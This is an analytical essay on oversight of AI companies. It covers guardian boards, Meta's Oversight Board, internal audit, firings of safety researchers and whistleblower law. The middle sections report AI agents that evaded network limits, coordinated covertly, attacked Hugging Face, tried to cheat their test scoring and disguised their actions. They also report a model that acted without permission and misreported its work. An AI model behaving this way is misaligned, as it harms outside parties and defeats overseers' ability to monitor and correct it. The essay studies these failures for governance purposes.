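All this suggests that overseers usually do too little. But EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, a summary of a 2026 paper with the same title, warns that mission guardians who choose their own successors may do too much. They answer to no one and gain nothing personally from getting a decision right, so they may hurt both the investors and the mission. The paper calls this "double trouble" and finds it at two of the three companies that have had such guardians, OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The third is Anthropic.

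When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because they objected to sales in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the sales the directors had tried to end could continue.

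This is a warning against making a decision without being able to carry it through, and it could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the comparison is weaker in other respects.

According to the summary, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions in market value. It is hard to say how much of the damage came from its ice cream business, because Unilever's troubles had several causes. In December 2021 it had also offered £50 billion for a consumer health business. Shareholders hated the idea when it became public the following month, and Unilever gave up.

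The directors of Ben & Jerry's also had limited power. They could not dismiss the brand's chief executive, whom Unilever appointed after consulting them. In 2025 they complained in court that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission. Their decision on Israel failed because Unilever owned the business and could sell the rights without their consent. One could as easily conclude that they had too little power for the job as that they had too much.

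The OpenAI Foundation is in a much stronger position than the ice-cream directors because it appoints the company's directors and nobody above it can reverse its decisions. A mistake by the Foundation could therefore do more harm. Its safety committee has nevertheless delayed models at least twice without noticeably hurting the company. The two failures the paper describes both involved guardians who started a large public dispute. Asking for another month of tests is a much smaller step, and the guardians can reverse it.

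Three companies are also too few for "two out of three" to be a reliable failure rate, and the count depends on a narrow definition of guardians. In Denmark, foundations that choose their own boards have controlled large companies for generations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, holds about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and about 77% of the votes. In 2025, after a steep fall in the share price, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive with the Foundation's support. The Foundation later disagreed with the company's directors over how fast to renew the board, and the chair and six others left. Investors complained, but there was no mass walkout and the company continued to make drugs.

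The Danish foundation was trying to improve the business, so it did not disagree with investors about profit. It also owns enough of the company to lose heavily from a bad decision. The old OpenAI directors and the guardians of Ben & Jerry's had no such stake, but the OpenAI Foundation now owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI. The paper argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the danger of guardians doing too much. That seems too pessimistic, because directors are unlikely to wreck the company over a principle if their charity's endowment would lose tens of billions of dollars. They are more likely to approve something they should have stopped, which is the usual criticism of guardians and one the paper accepts.

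The paper predicts that any company that installs guardians in future will copy Anthropic's "kill switch", the 2023 clause that let a large enough majority of shareholders abolish its trust. The threat of abolition would discourage guardians from ruining investors, but also from rightly blocking a dangerous model, because investors would be angry either way and might not be able to tell the difference until later.

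### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot bind

A company can also give outsiders the final say on particular decisions without letting them dismiss anyone. Meta did this with its Oversight Board, a group of lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians who review the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta announced the plan after a series of scandals, and the board took its first cases in 2020.

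The Oversight Board's rulings on whether Meta must remove or keep a particular post are binding, unless complying would break the law. Its wider recommendations are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) counts more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are both members of the board, so they have some interest in its reputation, though they call it "far from perfect".

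The 75% adoption rate may overstate the board's influence, because it counts a small change to a help page the same as a new policy. The board may also have learned to ask for things that Meta will accept. In January 2025 Meta made one of its largest changes in years without waiting for the board's advice, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful speech. The board complained three months later that Meta had acted hastily. It could still overrule Meta on individual posts, but it had no power to restore the old rules.

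Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust from which it cannot take money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. This protects members from a sudden cut after a ruling Meta dislikes. But the money will eventually run out, and only Meta is likely to replace it, so members still have some reason to avoid antagonizing the company. An endowment whose returns covered the board's expenses would remove that pressure. At a 4% return, a board that cost $30 million a year would need about $750 million, which the largest AI companies could afford.

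Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They propose funding that the company cannot withdraw, and fixed, staggered terms during which members can be removed only for cause. They criticise Anthropic's trust because its governing agreement is not public and its trustees serve only one-year terms. Short terms make it easier to replace a bad overseer, but a good overseer who becomes unpopular also risks being replaced.

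The members argue that much of their board's design would carry over to AI. The publishing and the protected funding probably would, but the cases are very different. Anyone can read a disputed post, obeying a ruling on it costs Meta almost nothing, and the board normally has up to 90 days to decide. A ruling on whether to release a model would depend on confidential tests and could cost a company a large part of its revenue, and a competitor might release something more dangerous during a 90-day review.

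OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a product, which Meta's Oversight Board cannot, but it doesn't publish its decisions. The committee could publish its reasons, as the Oversight Board does, but on a different timetable, deciding within days and publishing a few months later, once the company had fixed whatever the committee was worried about.

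## Can internal review catch what leaders and safety staff get wrong?

Meta's Oversight Board normally takes up a case after Meta has acted. Reviewers inside a company can spot a problem while there is still time to fix it, but the company pays their salaries. Banks and other large companies organise such reviewers in a standard way, which AI companies have copied only in part.

### The three lines model

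The three lines model divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line runs the business and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as lawyers and security staff, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are managing risk properly and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Schuett writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that most listed companies use the model and that it is especially popular in finance.

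At an AI company, the researchers who train models belong to the first line. Safety staff are harder to place. Designing a model's safeguards is first-line work, but a team that then judges whether its own safeguards are good enough is doing second-line work.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs to the second line. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a group of safety leaders from across the company who assess what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, so the SSC is the kind of body that internal auditors would report to, and is not internal audit either.

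Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Under the 2024 version of that policy, the officer approved decisions to train and release models and handled reports that the company had broken its own rules. This is mostly second-line work, though approving a release also makes the officer partly responsible for it. Two co-founders have held the post, first Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. A co-founder can stand up to the chief executive more easily than a compliance manager could. But both men belong to Founder LLC and have valuable stakes in the company, so neither is independent of its leadership.

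### Schuett's case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues that AI companies need the third line as well. Companies already test their own models, and an internal auditor would check whether their way of testing works. For example, the auditor might check that a team tested the same version of a model that the company released, and that the results reached someone with the authority to stop the release.

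Schuett expects an audit unit to find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers somewhere to go. All three could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when they heard second-hand that a senior manager had said Sam Altman misdescribed a safety review. An audit unit could have checked whether the review took place and asked the company's lawyer what he had told Altman.

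An audit report would also make it harder for directors to ignore a problem. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on management's reports, but a director who had read an auditor's warning could hardly claim that protection for trusting a reassuring summary.

Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, and another that found internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Many of these findings are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for good auditors. Fraud also leaves records that auditors know how to read, but nobody has an established method for auditing a search for dangers that no model has yet shown.

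Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors being able to recognise a bad practice. Capture and poor judgement are risks even in banking, where internal audit is most established. Wells Fargo had a large internal audit department while its employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2020 a federal regulator brought charges over this against the bank's former chief auditor, who contested them.

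The main limit on internal audit at an AI company may be the auditors' ability. They would need to understand how researchers train and test models, and the people who understand this best can usually earn more by training and testing models themselves. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be enough, but calls it an "obvious first step".

### What twelve companies have promised

Most AI companies had not publicly taken that step by the end of 2025. That December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They weighted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored every company on each. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

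They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance, which covers who decides and who checks, has the widest gap. Companies also have the least excuse here, because they can borrow methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75% because it describes its Responsible Scaling Officer in some detail.

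These scores rate what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company with an excellent audit team that its framework never mentions would get zero, while one that promised an audit and never carried it out could do well. The scores also depend on demanding criteria that some of the same researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, had helped to develop. The median of 18% is therefore better evidence of how little the companies have committed to than of how dangerous they are. SaferAI does not seem to have published newer scores by early December 2026, and some companies may have improved.

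Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promise only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. Companies have some reason to keep their promises vague, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

Most of the twelve also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified in advance. OpenAI encountered such a risk a few months later.

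### How OpenAI missed the warnings

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were taking a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Many copies of the models ran as agents, working on tasks by themselves. The table follows the people who were supervising the models, based mainly on OpenAI's account.

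| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving around the network | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
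| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
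| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the June alert.

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, who they were, or who received their advice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company's account contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Agents in a hacking test are expected to hack, so the staff may have taken strange activity as a sign that the test was working. They may also have assumed that the agents could not get out.

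Even so, stopping would have cost little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would have cost OpenAI $1 million and an attack on another company would have done $50 million of damage. Pausing would have been worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 2%. But most of that damage would have fallen on the other company. If the staff gave the damage only a tenth of its true weight, they would have let the test continue unless they thought the chance was above 20%.

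The response on 5 July was more serious, but it treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Another team at the company had seen both the communication and the internet access in May. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July. If the people who approved the restart had known what that team had seen, they might have asked whether the same models would find another way out.

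OpenAI also had software that might have helped. It reads the reasoning that models write down as they work and flags signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software monitored many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had already received one on 27 June.

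OpenAI learned what had happened partly from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked for them to be cancelled. They then discovered that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI described its own failure in two documents on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the shorter post for the public. The second wording is closer to admitting that somebody made a mistake, though neither document names anyone.

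An internal auditor probably would not have stopped the test on 27 June, because auditors aren't on call. But an auditor doing an ordinary audit in the spring could have asked which tests ran without monitoring and who had the authority to stop one, questions OpenAI has since had to answer. After 5 July, an auditor with access to every team could also have asked whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, but might not have thought to ask, or might not have found the right team in the two days before the restart.

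### A new rule and its first test

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They would therefore need evidence of safety to continue, whereas the June test went on because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

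A similar incident followed on 20 September, when an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the staff seem to have missed the 30-minute limit by a wide margin. They may have given it a lower rating, but then it is unclear what they would count as serious. Still, they stopped the run within hours, whereas in the summer it had taken weeks.

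### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agents in much more detail than OpenAI's account does. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the period they studied, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

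The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, but they matter because any future reviewer would have to rely on the same kind of record.

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of its terms, but they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

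They needed those models because there was far too much material for three people to read. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' explanations, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The largest gap was in examining people's decisions. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another attack, and the events of May, so nobody from outside the company has published an examination of why the staff let the test continue in June or why OpenAI approved the restart in July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, also told the newspaper that the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

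In an unusually frank footnote about another pressure, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI also deserves some credit. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it shared more data after they pointed out gaps.

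METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the researchers would be able to run the models involved and study their training data. This would be a large improvement, but the plan is mainly meant to explain why models misbehave. Air accident investigators interview the crew, mechanics and managers as well as examining the aircraft, and the airline does not choose which period they can examine. An investigator of an AI company would need similar access to staff, messages and records of decisions.

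### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, internal review at OpenAI had a more encouraging result. On 28 September the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Tests had found that the model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

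The second line seems to have worked. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers, and the company accepted a visible delay because of them. The model was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks, so OpenAI was holding back a product that customers would have paid for.

But OpenAI has not said who decided on the delay. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the delay to Altman, the SSC may have asked for it, or executives may have decided by themselves after reading the test results. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman himself explained on social media why OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, but that doesn't prove who made that decision either.

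The missing name matters because it leaves unclear whether anyone could have overruled Altman. If he agreed with the researchers, the episode shows that he listened to them this time. If the researchers or the committee could have stopped the release over his objections, OpenAI has a check that would still work under a less careful chief executive.

It was also a fairly easy time to be cautious. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a very capable model. The company had just paused training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. A delay then hurt OpenAI less, and earned it more goodwill, than one that left it without a competitive product.

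OpenAI was still willing to release some dangerous models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which OpenAI handled by strengthening its protections. The concern with Astra was what users might do with it, whereas researchers doubted that GPT-6.1 would stay within the limits a user had set.

A release is also easier to review than a test. Somebody has to approve it, usually after weeks of preparation, and journalists and customers notice if the release doesn't happen. On 27 June the test was already running and would continue unless someone spoke up. But requiring approval is not enough by itself. OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July, but the people responsible for the response lacked the information from May.

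### What makes a reviewer independent?

A second reviewer is useful mainly if they can notice what the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 9%. If the second reviewer only reads the first one's summary, that chance is 30%, because the summary won't include a problem the first reviewer missed. If the second reviewer relies on the summary half the time and investigates properly the other half, the chance is 19.5%.

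A reviewer with a separate employer can still depend on the company under review. METR and Redwood did not work for OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which period they could study and supplied the transcripts. An internal auditor on OpenAI's payroll would have been at the company in May, and might have been more independent in practice if he or she could choose what to examine, talk to any employee and send the results to directors without a manager editing them.

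Pay and career hopes can still make reviewers lenient. An auditor who wants a job on the research team has a reason to go easy on it, as does an outside organisation that wants to be invited back. A company could pay its auditors well in cash instead of share options, so that a warning that delayed a product would not cost them money. It could also regularly bring in outsiders to check the auditors' work, as the profession's standards require.

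The head of internal audit needs protection from the people they criticise. Under those same standards, the board should approve their appointment and removal, so that a chief executive could not quietly replace a critical auditor. This protects the auditor only if the board is independent of management. At OpenAI, the SSC would be a better place to send audit reports than the company's board, because neither the SSC's chair nor Paul Christiano sits on that board. At Anthropic, the company's president chairs the board, so an audit unit would do better to report to the directors the trust elects.

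## Who can dismiss safety staff, and what protects them?

Most safety staff have far less job protection than a head of internal audit is supposed to have. They can usually be dismissed by managers who also want the models finished. A manager who dislikes a safety team's conclusions can also weaken the team without dismissing anyone, by cutting its computing power, moving it under a different boss or breaking it up. Most of these things have happened to OpenAI's safety staff since 2024, though the company has given other reasons for them.

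### OpenAI's safety staff in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. He wrote a memo about weak security and sent it to the board. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says that leaders were very unhappy about the memo and that he received an official warning. OpenAI fired him several months later, in April 2024. The immediate cause was that he had shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers, which he says was normal at the time. He also says OpenAI told him that, if not for the memo, he would only have been warned.

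OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story for The Information, could not establish what he or a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, had allegedly leaked. A spokeswoman later said that Aschenbrenner's complaints to the board had not led to his dismissal. No independent party has published a finding on who was right. Sharing the document might have justified dismissal by itself, but if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for giving directors the kind of information they had lacked in 2023.

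OpenAI closed the Superalignment team about a month later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left, and Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the safety-focused staff had gone by August.

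OpenAI had a respectable reason for closing the team. The people who build models can easily ignore a separate safety team, and may listen more to a colleague who works beside them. But researchers spread across a company have no budget of their own and no leader who can complain publicly that they are short of computing power.

Some of those who left simply wanted to work elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for all of them, but he described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish.

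### The price of criticising a former employer

Kokotajlo gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI had routinely asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who broke the promise stood to lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), according to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan. Researchers may have most of their wealth in such shares, so the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work could lose much of their wealth by talking about it.

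The agreements became public in May 2024. OpenAI then told current and former staff that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whatever they had signed, and said it had never done so. That removed the main threat. But employees of an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges, so OpenAI can still hurt critics by excluding them. Five senators asked OpenAI to rule this out too in a July 2024 letter, according to Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI replied by repeating its promise not to cancel equity. A stock market listing would solve most of this problem, because former employees could sell to anyone.

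### Safety teams under a research vice president

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had led its alignment research, and made her vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen also wanted safety staff to influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly.

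One vice president, Glaese, is now responsible both for research and for the people who judge whether its results are safe. If a safety finding threatens to delay a research project, she can settle the matter without telling Altman or any director. The arrangement could also bring safety warnings earlier, when they are easier to act on, and Glaese has worked on safety herself.

The results of the reorganisation so far are mixed. The attack on Hugging Face began within days of it, too soon for the new structure to have caused the attack. In September the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, so safety findings could still stop a release.

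### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. All three had criticised the industry's direction. Korbak and Balesni had led an influential paper on reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. They wanted companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning.

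*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Over the summer Balesni helped write a proposal for such an agreement and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began looking for the leaker, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential outside the company.

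The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it. None of them got a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

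OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and said the company never dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI also agreed with their main recommendations. The company does have secrets to protect. Police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could show whether an employee broke the rules.

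The public evidence does not settle who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, but he accepted that OpenAI might have good legal or practical reasons for silence. The procedure is easier to judge. OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it and decided the penalty, and if it put nothing in writing, the researchers had little to answer. They wrote to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), among others, a week later, but there is no public sign that the committee reviewed the dismissals.

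Even if OpenAI was right, the way it acted may discourage others. Korbak, who is not a neutral witness, said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

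### What have resignations changed?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He noticed that exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the first to go. For example, parents who move their children to a private school are often the ones who would have fought hardest to improve the public one. OpenAI lost people of this kind in 2024. Leike went to Anthropic, where he could continue his research but could no longer argue with Altman from inside OpenAI.

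Raising concerns inside the company has often failed too. In their letter, the House Democrats cite a New York Times report that two employees warned OpenAI's executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. As far as is known, the company neither punished the employees nor acted on their warning.

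Hirschman thought that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. The staff revolt of 2023 showed how powerful this threat is when nearly everyone makes it, but a company can usually replace one unhappy researcher. He also pointed out that people can't escape a public harm by leaving the organization that causes it, and a researcher who quits an AI company still has to live with whatever it builds. Researchers may therefore stay in the hope of preventing something worse, and the worse things get, the easier it is for them to believe they are needed. Hirschman had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their jobs, and he wished more of them had resigned and said why.

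Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing on X that AI companies were racing to build self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Coxon was not one of the safety staff; he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He left two months before any of his equity vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Anthropic has long answered the charge of racing by arguing that if others are going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the front.

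Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. Coxon probably deserves some of the credit, but METR had just published its account of the Hugging Face attack, and nearly 1,400 people had signed a petition to pace AI development. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of staff at the leading companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a warning that the world was in peril (Müller, 2026, *The world is in peril*). His resignation made headlines but drew no similar response, so timing seems to have mattered more than the person's job.

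The clearest change to follow a resignation was that OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity. OpenAI also announced the SSC less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism, although it may have been planning the committee already. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, calls the record of public pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" for the effort involved. He argues that companies worry about losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. This is plausible, since skilled researchers can find other jobs. But dropping the equity threat was a small concession for OpenAI, and no resignation is known to have stopped a model or removed an executive.

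### What the whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws are meant to make it safer for staff to speak up. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has rules specifically for companies that train the largest models. Illinois passed a similar law in July, and a federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | Remedy for retaliation |
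|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The employee can sue and ask for a court order |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Covered employees" | Much the same | The attorney general enforces the act, with no private suits under it |
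| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | AI employees, though not all contracted evaluators | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, among other things | Suits that an arbitration clause signed beforehand could not block |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that New York's general law can protect someone who reports a danger that threatens only one person. SB 53 is also unclear about which employees count as responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to safety probably do.

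The whistleblower protections in California's AI law do not cover contractors. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors from the bill among its late amendments. AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in models, so the law does not protect some of the people most likely to find a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that critics say such changes made the law much weaker than it looks.

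California law gives employees some help in court. An employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and has to consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees. Under California's older whistleblower law, any employee, not only safety staff, can report a company that breaks its own published safety framework.

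SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously, give them monthly updates on their reports, and share all reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A quarter is a long time in AI, but directors who read these reports no longer depend entirely on the chief executive to learn about problems.

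The law would be hard to apply to the three OpenAI researchers. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague who can investigate, but not conversations with METR or Redwood. Balesni's warning to a senior executive is more likely to be protected, but a court might decide that his worry about future model designs was too general to count as a "specific and substantial" danger. If the court did accept the warning, OpenAI would finally have to produce its evidence, and would need strong proof that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information.

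Fines are unlikely to deter anyone. The maximum for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every eleven minutes. An employee may have far more at stake. A hypothetical researcher with $2 million of unvested shares who sees a 20% chance of being fired for giving a warning faces an expected loss of $400,000. The prospect of damages matters much more to both sides than fines do.

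Illinois may offer safety staff less protection. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) does not include retaliation in its list of violations that can lead to fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences. Employees may therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new rules may also not apply until January 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

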